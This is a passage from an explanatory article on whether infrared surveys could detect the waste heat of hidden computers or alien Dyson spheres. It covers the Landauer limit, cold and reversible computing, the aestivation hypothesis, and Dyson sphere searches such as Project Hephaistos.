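A rock is colder the farther it is from the Sun, but a computer's radiator has to stay warm enough to radiate away the chips' heat. The table gives the temperature of a dark rock that spreads its heat evenly and the temperature of the hottest point on one that rotates very slowly.

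| Distance from the Sun | Evenly warmed rock | Hottest point on a slowly rotating rock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 AU | 333 K | 471 K |
| 1 AU | 278 K | 394 K |
| 2.5 AU (main asteroid belt) | 176 K | 249 K |
| 5 AU (near Jupiter's orbit) | 124 K | 176 K |
| 30 AU (near Neptune's orbit) | 51 K | 72 K |

Sunlight can heat a bare rock to 330 K within about 1.4 AU of the Sun, but a rock at 5 AU stays far cooler. A small, isolated object at 330 K that far out would need its own heat source. Jupiter's moon Io has volcanoes hotter than that, but astronomers can rule it out by its known position.

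#### In the main asteroid belt

Comparing an object's brightness in NEO Surveyor's two bands gives a rough temperature. The 330 K source is about 11 times as bright at 8 micrometers as at 4.6. For a rock near Earth, the ratio ranges from about 7 to 23, so the machine would not stand out. For a rock 2.5 AU from the Sun, the ratio is about 30 to 45, even after allowing for the sunlight it reflects at 4.6 micrometers.

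NEO Surveyor could detect the gigawatt source in both bands from as far as 2.1 to 2.8 AU, so it could reveal a machine of that size in much of the inner and middle belt if someone checked for the unusual ratio. The software that Mainzer and colleagues describe rates whether a track is real and whether the object looks like a comet, so a search for excess heat would need an extra step.

#### Near Jupiter's orbit

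At 5 AU the machine would be too faint for NEO Surveyor's shorter band, and the one remaining infrared measurement would not be enough to determine its temperature. An astronomer who assumed the object was a sunlit rock would calculate a width of about 10 kilometers, because a cold rock has to be that large to emit as much light at 8 micrometers as the hot machine does.

Rubin could test this assumption. A dark 10-kilometer rock at that distance has a visible magnitude of about 21, easily bright enough for Rubin to detect, while the 690-meter machine would be about magnitude 27. If Rubin found nothing at the right position, a rock there would have to reflect less than about 0.4 percent of sunlight, whereas the darkest asteroids in Mainzer and colleagues' model reflect 1.5 percent.

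This test works for a compact machine with a nuclear reactor but could miss a solar-powered one. Sunlight at 5 AU is 1/25 as strong as at Earth, so a gigawatt facility would need about 100 square kilometers of array. If the array were as dark as an asteroid, it would reflect about as much light as the 10-kilometer rock, so Rubin's measurement would look normal.

A longer observation at 4.6 micrometers could still distinguish the machine from the rock. At that wavelength, the machine's brightness would be about 21 microjanskys (millionths of a jansky) and the rock's about 4. NEO Surveyor can stop on a target and take up to 20 times as many exposures, which would lower its detection limit to between 15 and 27 microjanskys. It will do this sparingly, mainly for asteroids that might hit Earth, so someone would first need a reason to suspect the object.

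### Searches for distant planets

Astronomers have also used infrared surveys to look for undiscovered planets far beyond Neptune. Kevin Luhman compared WISE images taken at different times to find faint objects that moved against the background stars. *Discovery of a ~250 K Brown Dwarf at 2 pc from the Sun* (Luhman 2014) reports one such object, a brown dwarf, which has a mass between that of a planet and a star. It is a little over 7 light-years away and colder than a computer's radiator, but WISE could detect it because it is about as wide as Jupiter and gives off more than 10 billion gigawatts.

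*Discovery of a Binary Brown Dwarf at 2 Parsecs from the Sun* (2013) reported a pair of brown dwarfs about 6.5 light-years from the Sun. Earlier searches probably missed them because astronomers tended to avoid the crowded plane of the galaxy.

Luhman also looked for planets belonging to the Sun. He ruled out a planet like Jupiter within 82,000 AU and one like Saturn within 28,000 AU. A different model of how giant planets cool gives a limit of 26,000 AU for an object of Jupiter's mass. These limits do little to rule out computers, because Jupiter would give off several hundred million gigawatts of its own heat even far from the Sun. A one-gigawatt machine would have to come within 1.4 AU of the telescope to be as bright as the faintest objects in Luhman's search.

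More recent searches have looked for Planet Nine, a planet several times as massive as Earth that some astronomers think could explain the clustered orbits of objects beyond Neptune. In 2018 Aaron Meisner and colleagues searched three-quarters of the sky in WISE images and did not find it. The planet may be only 30 to 50 K. At that temperature it would shine most strongly at 60 to 100 micrometers, far beyond WISE's range.

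In 2025 Terry Long Phan and colleagues therefore compared two older surveys at those wavelengths, made by the satellites IRAS in 1983 and AKARI in 2006. They looked for a source that had moved as far in 23 years as a planet 500 to 700 AU away would. Thirteen pairs of sources matched that motion, and one still looked promising after the team inspected the images. But two sightings were not enough to determine its orbit, or even to confirm that both were of the same object.

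## Computing in the cold of the outer solar system

The WISE and NEO Surveyor telescopes observe at wavelengths too short to detect a computer running at 30 or 40 K. Even operators with no wish to hide might choose to run a computer that cold, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggest that advanced machines might therefore settle in the cold outer solar system, in a "technological zone" comparable to the warmer habitable zone where life can arise.

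### The least heat a computation can release

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k T ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. At 30 K the maximum is ten times higher.

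The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit may be 0 or 1 before erasure but is always 0 afterward, so its entropy, a measure of disorder, falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T, so colder surroundings need less heat to gain the same entropy. The limit applies to any machine that erases bits, including a quantum computer, as *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains.

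The radiator itself has to be cold to get this saving. Refrigerating the chips doesn't achieve this, because the refrigerator's work also ends up as heat, as it does with a cold shield. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the radiator has to shed as much heat per erasure as if the chips ran at the radiator's temperature.

### Less heat, but a much larger radiator

Suppose a computer at the Landauer limit erases N bits a second. Its heat is P = N k T ln 2, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the surface it needs to radiate that heat:

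A = P / (ε σ T⁴) = N k ln 2 / (ε σ T³)

As a computer's radiator gets colder, the heat it must shed falls in proportion to the temperature, but the area it needs grows as 1/T³. The table shows this for one computer making 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second, assuming the radiator is a perfect emitter that absorbs nothing.

| Radiator temperature | Heat | Emitting surface | Wavelength of peak emission |
|---|---|---|---|
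| 300 K | 1 GW | 2.2 km² | 10 micrometers |
| 100 K | 330 MW | 59 km² | 29 micrometers |
| 30 K | 100 MW | 2,200 km² | 97 micrometers |
| 10 K | 33 MW | 59,000 km² | 290 micrometers |

Cooling from 300 K to 30 K therefore cuts the heat tenfold and multiplies the radiator's area by a thousand.

The astronomer Jason Wright's *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) studied a similar trade-off for Dyson spheres, hypothetical swarms of collectors that capture much of a star's light. At fixed power, the amount of computing rises only as the fourth root of the radiator's area, so doubling the area adds about 20 percent, and it takes 16 times the area to double the computing. Wright also found that a computer shedding its heat as radiation can do a third more computing than the simple formula allows, because radiation carries extra entropy. His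 earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020) concluded that computing benefits more from larger, colder structures than other uses of starlight do, but with strongly diminishing returns.

If material is scarce, a solar-powered computer can do more computing close to the Sun. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun, while a panel's temperature falls only with the square root of that distance. Moving a panel of fixed size from 1 AU to 100 AU cuts its power 10,000-fold but the energy needed for each erasure only tenfold, so it does a thousandth of the computing. Wright concludes that anyone without enough material to surround a star should put it as close to the star as the machinery can tolerate. Cold computing suits an owner who has plenty of material but little fuel, or one who wants to hide.

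### Present chips gain little from the cold

Today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists typical energy figures, which the table compares with the limit at 300 K.

| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 50 million |
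| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 200 million |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² joules | 1.7 billion |

The comparison makes arithmetic look less efficient than it is, because one such operation changes many bits inside the chip. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns against comparing the two directly for this reason. But even the most efficient gate is tens of thousands of times above the limit.

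Most of this energy goes into charging and discharging wires and transistors, and it does not fall in proportion to temperature. Cooling does reduce electrical resistance and the current that leaks through transistors when they are off. But if the energy per operation stayed the same, a one-gigawatt data center at 30 K would still shed one gigawatt of heat. Its radiator would need 22,000 square kilometers of surface, about the area of New Jersey and 10,000 times the area needed at 300 K.

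Slowing down existing hardware is not enough to reach the limit either. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), researchers erased bits in silicon memory cells while counting individual electrons. They did not reach the limit, even when they erased so slowly that more time would have made no difference, because they could not start the cell in thermal equilibrium. The experiments that had confirmed the limit used tiny particles in liquid, trapped ions and nanoscale magnets, which are very different from ordinary computer memory.

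Engineers may also be able to save a lot of energy without any cooling. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that the human brain, at body temperature, does roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much computing per joule as current AI hardware.

### What reversible computing would change

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasures. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 that any computation can run reversibly. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, then retraces its steps until its memory returns to its starting state. Landauer's limit then applies only to setting up blank memory and correcting errors. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* argues that continued progress in supercomputing will eventually require this approach.

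The London company Vaire Computing tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Its circuits can undo a calculation instead of erasing the inputs. Its voltages also rise and fall gradually, so some of the electrical energy returns to a power supply on the chip for reuse.

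Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving a reversible chip's clock speed cuts its energy use to a quarter. Two chips at half speed could then do the work of one at full speed with half the power.

If that relationship held much further, an owner could reduce heat by adding hardware. A thousand times as many chips, each running at a thousandth of the speed, would turn a one-gigawatt computer into a one-megawatt one. At the 11 kilograms per kilowatt of Nvidia's GB200 rack, the original computer would weigh 11,000 tonnes and the slow version 11 million tonnes. At room temperature, leakage would end the savings well before that point, because every extra chip leaks current whether it runs fast or slowly. Leakage falls steeply in the cold, so a cold reversible computer could run much more slowly and efficiently than a warm one. Nobody has built anything close to this,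 and a saving of 30 percent barely changes a facility's brightness.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that alien civilizations are saving their energy until the universe cools. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and offered it as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens.

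The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, now has a temperature of 2.7 K and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will drop below a permanent floor of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, which the accelerating expansion sets. By Landauer's formula, a joule used then would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used today. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth converted to energy in that era would support more computing than the observable universe could now.

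The hypothesis depends on six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations matured long before humanity.
2. They can spread across large regions and control the matter there.
3. They can coordinate their own members.
4. They can defend their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some of them choose to wait.
6. Waiting is almost invisible from outside.

By the paper's own figures, the gain from waiting would probably be much smaller than 10³⁰. Computing produces heat, and at 10⁻³⁰ K even a civilization the size of a galaxy supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. If ordinary matter decays after 10³³ years, a civilization that used up a supercluster's matter by then would run at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. That is about 360,000 times colder than today's cosmic background, so the civilization would still have a strong reason to wait.

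A sleeping civilization should also protect its supplies, and astronomers could look for signs of this. Sandberg and colleagues predict that processes that permanently waste matter, such as gas escaping from galaxies, would be weaker than expected. Galaxy clusters might also be more massive than standard cosmology predicts, if a civilization had gathered extra matter before cosmic expansion carried it away. Steering a galaxy to avoid a collision could release as much light as 500 trillion Suns, and astronomers have seen nothing like that. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers nearby care only about their own region or place little value on keeping distant matter connected.

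Participants in a 2017 forum discussion, also titled *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, doubted that every civilization would wait. One pointed out that the amount of starlight going to waste is still enormous, even if it is small compared with the later reward. Civilizations that use energy quickly would also grow faster than sleeping ones, and a single civilization that did not wait would be enough to produce visible engineering. The paper's answer is that sleepers would leave machines behind to stop others from wasting resources, which makes the hypothesis depend heavily on the fourth assumption.

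### The reply that waiting gains nothing

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object to the hypothesis's physics and argue that a computer uses up negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy is the amount by which a system falls short of its greatest possible disorder. One bit of it is enough to erase one bit of information at any temperature. Under Landauer's formula, cold seems essential only if the computer has to dump its entropy into the cosmic background.

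Today's universe offers many other places to put entropy. If a civilization controls a hot body and a cold one, an engine running on the heat that flows between them can erase bits and push their entropy into the cold body until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the pair began from equilibrium, so waiting doesn't increase that number. No heat has to escape into space, and the energy is still there for later use.

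Waiting would benefit a civilization only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought that matter to one temperature. From then on, it could get useful work only from the growing temperature difference between its matter and the cooling sky. Hanson adds in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that aliens might still want to compute slowly, since slow operations waste less, but should start as soon as possible.

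A defender of the hypothesis could answer that no store of heat is perfectly insulated. Heat that leaks out today goes into a 2.7 K sky, and its owner can no longer use it when the sky is colder. That is a reason to keep leaks small, but not to stay dormant for the next trillion years. Bennett and colleagues have the stronger argument about thermodynamics, though Sandberg and colleagues are still right that the same matter could eventually support far more computing in a colder universe.

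Putting entropy into nearby matter could also hide a computer in the solar system. A cubic kilometer of ice at 50 K can absorb about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ joules as it warms to just below melting, enough to take in a gigawatt of waste heat for eight years. An icy body 10 kilometers wide could absorb a gigawatt for about 4,000 years, and heat released a kilometer below the surface would take centuries to leak out. This would work with ordinary warm chips. The owner would have to run pipes through cubic kilometers of ice, and would need a nuclear reactor for power because a large solar array would be visible.

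### How cold sunlit objects are

Sunlight sets a minimum temperature for anything it falls on. The next table extends the earlier calculation for dark rocks to greater distances. The third column is for a flat panel that faces the Sun and radiates only from its back, as in Wright's model.

| Distance from the Sun | Dark rock | Sun-facing panel | Peak wavelength for the rock | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
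| 30 AU | 51 K | 72 K | 57 micrometers | 1.5 W/m² |
| 100 AU | 28 K | 39 K | 104 micrometers | 0.14 W/m² |
| 1,000 AU | 9 K | 12 K | 330 micrometers | 0.0014 W/m² |

Even between the stars, starlight and the cosmic background would keep a black object at about 3.5 K, based on Ćirković and Bradbury's values for both. Within about 86 AU of the Sun, sunlight alone keeps a dark rock above 30 K, so a 30 K radiator there must be shaded or stay edge-on to the Sun.

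### Looking for the heat of a cold panel

Water vapor in Earth's atmosphere blocks most light between about 30 and 300 micrometers, so a search for objects at 10 to 50 K needs a telescope in space. The largest space telescope for these wavelengths so far was the European Space Agency's Herschel, which had a 3.5-meter mirror and operated from 2009 to 2013. Its mirror was at about 85 K and glowed brightly at the wavelengths it observed, so a more sensitive telescope would need a mirror cooled to a few kelvins.

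The 100-megawatt computer at 30 K would need a panel about 33 kilometers on a side, radiating from both faces. Seen face on from 100 AU away, the panel's brightness would be about 1.6 microjanskys at 100 micrometers. Herschel's deepest images, which covered tiny patches of sky, could detect sources down to roughly 1,000 microjanskys. The all-sky survey by Japan's AKARI satellite was hundreds of times less sensitive than those images and could have detected the panel only from within about 0.2 AU.

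A warm computer doing the same work at the same distance would also escape every wide survey. Its gigawatt of heat would produce about 0.8 microjanskys at 10 micrometers, which the James Webb Space Telescope could detect within a few hours if astronomers knew where to point it. No existing telescope could detect the heat of the cold panel, even if its position were known. Running cold therefore hides a distant computer mainly from a targeted search.

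A future far-infrared telescope would also have trouble distinguishing an object from background galaxies. At 100 micrometers, a 3.5-meter mirror blurs each source to about 7 arcseconds, so the images of distant galaxies run together. Tracking movement would help, as it does in asteroid surveys, because Earth's orbit makes an object 100 AU away appear to drift by up to 1.5 arcseconds an hour.

The owner could make the panel even fainter by turning it edge-on to the Sun. From 100 AU, Earth is never more than 0.6 degrees from the Sun, so telescopes near Earth would see at most 1 percent of the panel's area. Those telescopes all lie in nearly the same direction, so one sunshade can block their view of a warm machine, which makes a cold shield more practical there than near Earth. An owner worried only about observers on Earth might not need cold chips.

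### Blocked starlight and reflected sunlight

A solar-powered computer can't turn edge-on, because its array has to face the Sun. At 100 AU, generating 100 megawatts with cells that are 25 percent efficient would take an array 54 kilometers on a side. If the array were as dark as an asteroid, its reflected sunlight would be about magnitude 30, roughly 250 times too faint for the Rubin Observatory to detect.

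The array would also block the light of any star it passed in front of. Earth moves at 30 kilometers a second, so the star would disappear for about two seconds. Astronomers have detected much smaller objects this way. In 2009, Hilke Schlichting and colleagues reported that the Hubble Space Telescope's guidance sensors had recorded a star dimming briefly when an object about a kilometer wide and about 45 AU away crossed in front of it.

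Such events are rare for any one object. Even a telescope that could watch all of the nearly two billion stars in the European Gaia catalog, many times a second, would see this array block one only once every few decades. A single event also would not distinguish an array from a rock. Blocked starlight would be more useful for checking an object astronomers had already found. Once they knew its orbit, they could predict when it would cross a star, place telescopes along the path of its shadow and measure its outline, which would be hard to explain as a rock's if it were a perfect square.

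### What the owner would pay

Avoiding a heat search this way would take a lot of material. At 10 kilograms per square meter, the top of Turyshev's range for radiators, the 33-kilometer panel would weigh 11 million tonnes, about 3,400 times as much as all the payloads launched in 2025. A film a hundred times lighter would still weigh 34 times as much. Launch monitoring would reveal the project long before any telescope could, unless the owner mined and built everything in space.

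The power supply could also reveal the computer. A reactor that turned a quarter of its heat into electricity would shed 300 megawatts of waste heat while supplying a 100-megawatt computer. A compact radiator for that heat would have to run at hundreds of kelvins, which would make the facility easier to detect in the mid-infrared than the computer alone. Radiating the reactor's waste heat at 30 K, like the computer's, would take four times the radiator area that the computer needs alone.

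The facility would also be slow to reach and to communicate with. Hardware from Earth would take 28 years to travel 100 AU at the speed of Voyager 1, about 3.6 AU a year, and signals would take 14 hours each way. At 1,000 AU, the trip would take nearly three centuries, and a signal's round trip would take more than 11 days. Those signal delays rule out conversation with users on Earth, though they would matter less for a calculation that runs for years.

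## Searches for the waste heat of Dyson spheres

No all-sky survey could detect a gigawatt computer 100 AU from the Sun, but a Dyson sphere that captured a tenth of a star's light would be visible from hundreds of light-years away. Astronomers have searched infrared surveys for Dyson spheres since the 1980s. They look only for the heat, regardless of whether the energy is used for computing.

### Dyson's argument

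In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that any civilization we find will probably be millions of years old and would have grown until it ran short of matter and energy. Growth of 1 percent a year multiplies an economy by a trillion in about 3,000 years, so the shortage would come early in its history. In our solar system, the largest supplies would be the Sun's light and Jupiter's mass. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three meters thick. Dyson had in mind a loose swarm of orbiting objects, not a solid shell.

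Collectors can't store a star's output for long, so they have to radiate as much energy as they absorb. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a complete sphere at 2 AU from the Sun would settle at about 278 K, within the 200 to 300 K that Dyson expected. The sphere would hide the star and appear from outside as a dark object comparable in size to Earth's orbit, radiating the star's total power at wavelengths around 10 micrometers.

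Dyson proposed scanning the whole sky for these objects. If that was too difficult, he suggested checking visible stars for unusually strong infrared light, since a civilization short of material might cover only part of its star.

### How to find an infrared excess

Checking a visible star takes four steps:

1. Measure the star's brightness in visible and near-infrared light, where collectors at room temperature emit almost nothing.
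2. Find the type of star that best fits those measurements.
3. Predict how bright such a star should be at longer wavelengths.
4. Compare the prediction with an infrared survey.

Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, describe a civilization's energy use with five quantities. The first four are fractions of the available starlight, which is the sunlight reaching Earth for humanity and the star's whole output for a Dyson sphere.

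| Symbol | Meaning | Value for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| α | Starlight collected | About 10⁻⁷ (solar panels) |
| ε | Energy from other sources | About 10⁻⁴ (mostly fossil fuels) |
| γ | Waste heat radiated as thermal light | About 10⁻⁴ |
| ν | Energy that leaves in other forms, such as radio waves or neutrinos | Negligible |
| T_waste | Temperature of the waste heat | About 285 K |

If a civilization isn't storing energy, what comes in must equal what goes out:

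α + ε = γ + ν

A civilization that runs on starlight and turns all of it into heat has α = γ. Treating both the star and the collectors as black bodies, its brightness at a wavelength λ, compared with that of the bare star, is:

1 − α + γ (T_star / T_waste)⁴ × B(λ, T_waste) / B(λ, T_star)

Here B is the brightness of a black body's surface at that wavelength and temperature. The next table gives the formula's results for a Sun-like star at 5,800 K with 10 percent of its light re-emitted at 300 K.

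| Wavelength | Brightness compared with the bare star |
|---|---|
| 0.55 micrometers (visible) | 0.90 |
| 3.4 micrometers | 0.91 |
| 4.6 micrometers | 1.2 |
| 12 micrometers | 61 |
| 22 micrometers | 210 |

A 10 percent drop in visible light would be easy to miss, because stars of the same type vary, but a 61-fold excess at 12 micrometers would be obvious. From 980 light-years away, the heat would measure about 105 millijanskys at 12 micrometers, roughly 100 times as bright as the faintest star the WISE survey could detect. Wright and colleagues therefore expected the main difficulty to be natural objects that look similar rather than faintness.

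### Carrigan's search for complete spheres

The 1983 IRAS survey was the first to cover nearly the whole sky in infrared and recorded about 250,000 sources. Several astronomers searched its data for Dyson spheres. One group checked 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light-years and found no likely cases, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014).

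Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, used IRAS spectra, which show how brightness varies with wavelength in much more detail than measurements in a few broad bands. He started with 11,224 sources and kept those that looked like black bodies between 100 and 600 K. Most of the others were dusty stars near the beginning or end of their lives. These stars can often be recognized by their dust, because silicon carbide grains glow strongly at 11.3 micrometers and silicates absorb or emit near 10 micrometers.

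Sixteen sources remained, and Carrigan considered only three especially interesting. The best match had a temperature of 376 K, but an astronomical database listed it as a carbon star, a dying star that produces a lot of dust. Its distance was unknown, so it could be either a Dyson sphere around a Sun-like star about 140 light-years away or a red giant more than 6,000 light-years away and about 2,000 times as luminous as the Sun.

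IRAS could have obtained a usable spectrum of a complete Dyson sphere around a Sun-like star within about 980 light-years, a region with roughly a million such stars. Carrigan's result suggests that complete spheres are rare there. However, he rejected 43 sources only because their spectra fitted a black body too poorly to support a claim, so some of them could still be Dyson spheres.

### A survey of 100,000 galaxies

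A civilization that spread through a galaxy might surround many of the stars there, so its waste heat could change the color of the whole galaxy. Wright and colleagues looked for this color change in WISE data as part of a project called G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies).

Dust limits how small a fraction of a galaxy's starlight a civilization could collect and still be detected by these searches. It absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared, just as collectors would. When Wright and colleagues fitted their model to an ordinary spiral galaxy, its dust looked like a civilization using 20 percent of the starlight. Very few galaxies appeared to exceed 40 percent, so a simple search works best well above that level.

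*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) reports that none of about 100,000 galaxies appeared to re-emit more than 85 percent of its starlight as waste heat. Five red spiral galaxies were harder to explain because they were bright in the mid-infrared but did not seem to be forming many stars. Dust that hides young stars would explain both observations, but the survey had not confirmed this.

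#### What a search that finds nothing can show

Finding nothing in a large sample limits how common something can be. If a fraction f of galaxies contained a detectable civilization, the chance of finding none among N galaxies would be about e^(−fN). That chance falls to 5 percent when fN is about 3, so the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is:

f = 3 / N

*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) applies this rule to galaxies. Applied to the G-HAT result, the rule implies that at most about 3 in 100,000 galaxies like those in the sample re-emit more than 85 percent of their starlight at temperatures WISE can detect.

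Astronomers can also limit how common Dyson spheres could be without explaining every unusual object they find. *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres* (2022) examined more than 100 million stars and counted those with an infrared excess. Dyson spheres of a given type can't be more common than the stars that look like them, which gave limits as low as about 1 in 100,000 stars. The true number could be zero, since dust and overlapping objects also cause excesses.

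### Seven candidates among five million stars

The next search examined individual stars. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) combined visible-light data from the Gaia satellite, near-infrared data from the ground-based 2MASS survey, and WISE data. Gaia also measures distances, so a distant giant could no longer be mistaken for a nearby Sun-like star.

Suazo and colleagues compared each star with 220,745 models, which they made by adding the effects of a Dyson sphere to measurements of 265 ordinary stars. The modeled spheres captured at least 10 percent of the star's light and had temperatures of 100 to 700 K.

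| Stage | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Stars within 980 light-years | About 5 million |
| Detected at both 12 and 22 micrometers | About 320,000 |
| Typical difference from the best model no more than 0.2 magnitudes | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No signs of youth, an unreliable distance or similar problems | 5,137 |
| Clear signals at both 12 and 22 micrometers | 368 |
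| Nothing suspicious in the images | 7 |

In the last step, Suazo and colleagues rejected 328 of the 368 stars because their light overlapped with another object's. The seven stars that passed were all M dwarfs, the smallest and coolest ordinary stars. Using a more detailed fit, the team estimated that 3 to 16 percent of these stars' light was re-emitted.

Suazo and colleagues said it was premature to attribute the excess to Dyson spheres, but no natural explanation fitted well either. Debris disks from colliding planets can produce a strong excess, but astronomers had never found such an extreme disk around an M dwarf of ordinary age.

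### The galaxies behind the stars

WISE images have a resolution of about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometers and 12 arcseconds at 22, so a star and a distant galaxy within a few arcseconds of each other appear as one object. Some galaxies contain a bright region around a black hole, wrapped in thick dust that hides it in visible light but glows in the infrared. A star in front of such a galaxy looks ordinary in visible light but seems to have a strong infrared excess.

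Radio observations provided the first firm evidence of this. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) found that a radio source near candidate G was an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked the other six candidates and three from later work. They tested whether the infrared light came from exactly the star's position and looked for faint galaxies in deeper images.

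Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to settle the cases of candidates D and E, finding a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each. Candidate D's star supplied about 80 percent of the light at 5.6 micrometers but only about 2 percent at 15 micrometers. A Dyson sphere at the fitted temperature would have been less than 0.01 arcseconds across, far too small for Webb to separate from its star.

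| Candidate | Fitted temperature | Fitted share of starlight | Result of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Radio source typical of an active galaxy, almost exactly behind the star |
| B | 275 K | 6% | Similar radio source about 3 arcseconds away, where the infrared light is centered |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Probable galaxy 3.5 arcseconds away, where the infrared light is centered |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Galaxy confirmed by Webb |
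| E | 180 K | 8% | Galaxy confirmed by Webb |
| F | 137 K | 3% | No galaxy found |
| G | 100 K | 13% | Active galaxy confirmed by radio telescopes |

Candidate F is the only one of the original seven without evidence of a background galaxy, but this is weak evidence that it lacks one. Ren and colleagues also found no clear sign of contamination in D or E, where evidence of background galaxies emerged later, and Webb has not observed F.

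#### Why the original estimate was too low

Suazo and colleagues had calculated that a suitable background galaxy would lie within 3.25 arcseconds of about 1 star in 90,000. At that rate, they expected such galaxies to contaminate about two of the roughly 200,000 stars with clear signals at 12 and 22 micrometers.

Zackrisson and colleagues point out that the calculation should have started with all five million stars. Some of those 200,000 probably had clear infrared signals only because a galaxy was behind them. Starting with five million gives about 60 chance alignments. That is too high, because other checks would have caught many of those galaxies, but it shows that seven false candidates would not be surprising.

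Future searches could check early on whether the infrared light is centered on the star. This would catch cases like B, C and G, but Zackrisson and colleagues note that it did not flag D and only marginally flagged E. Sharper images are more reliable, but no existing survey provides them for the whole sky at these wavelengths.

### What the heat can't show

According to OpenMind, Dyson eventually concluded that the infrared search had failed because natural sources were so common. Dust would remain a problem even without background galaxies. Suazo and colleagues point out that their model of a partial Dyson sphere is mathematically identical to a model of a thin disk of dust. A detailed spectrum could reveal minerals in the dust, but a smooth spectrum would not prove that the source was artificial.

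A Dyson sphere's total heat, like an orbital data center's, would not reveal the sphere's purpose or whether it was still running. Astronomers also could not compare its radiators with its collectors, because the whole swarm would appear as a single point and WISE's two useful bands are just enough to estimate one temperature and one total power.

### Could an advanced civilization avoid giving off heat?

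Nearly all the energy used in computing, transport and metabolism ends up as heat, even when it does useful work. Wright and colleagues use this point to answer a common objection that advanced civilizations might waste so little energy that searches for heat would miss them.

A civilization could send some of its energy away in another form, such as a radio beam. Thermodynamics limits that share to:

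1 − T_waste / T_star

For starlight at 5,800 K and waste heat at 290 K, the Carnot limit on efficiency is 95 percent, so at least 5 percent of the collected energy has to leave as heat. Storing the rest would only delay its release as heat, and using it to move planets or stars would eventually pull the system apart or heat it up.

Wright and colleagues concede that the search would miss a civilization that released its waste heat as neutrinos or transferred it to dark matter. But this would explain why astronomers find nothing anywhere only if nearly every advanced civilization did it. The same is true of waiting for a colder universe.

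Wright and colleagues argue that a cold radiator would rarely be worth building, although it requires no new physics. Lowering the waste heat temperature from 290 K to 29 K raises the maximum efficiency only from 95 to 99.5 percent, but requires 10,000 times the radiator area. They consider 150 to 600 K the reasonable range for waste heat temperatures. Their argument is weaker for computers near the Landauer limit, which benefit more from low temperatures.

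If the collectors in the earlier example radiated at 30 K instead of 300 K, they would add only about 0.6 percent to the star's brightness at 22 micrometers, and a search with WISE would miss them. At 100 micrometers, IRAS was sensitive enough to detect them from about 700 light-years away. But natural dust clouds, which are typically at 15 to 50 K, clutter the sky at that wavelength, so Carrigan left the 60- and 100-micrometer bands out of his main search.

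## Searches for alien probes near Earth and among the asteroids

Unlike a Dyson sphere, an interstellar probe might be only a few meters wide. Astronomers have looked for such probes in our solar system since 1979, mostly in small projects. The results show that astronomers have examined little of the solar system closely enough to find a small machine, whether aliens or humans built it.

### A computer sent to wait

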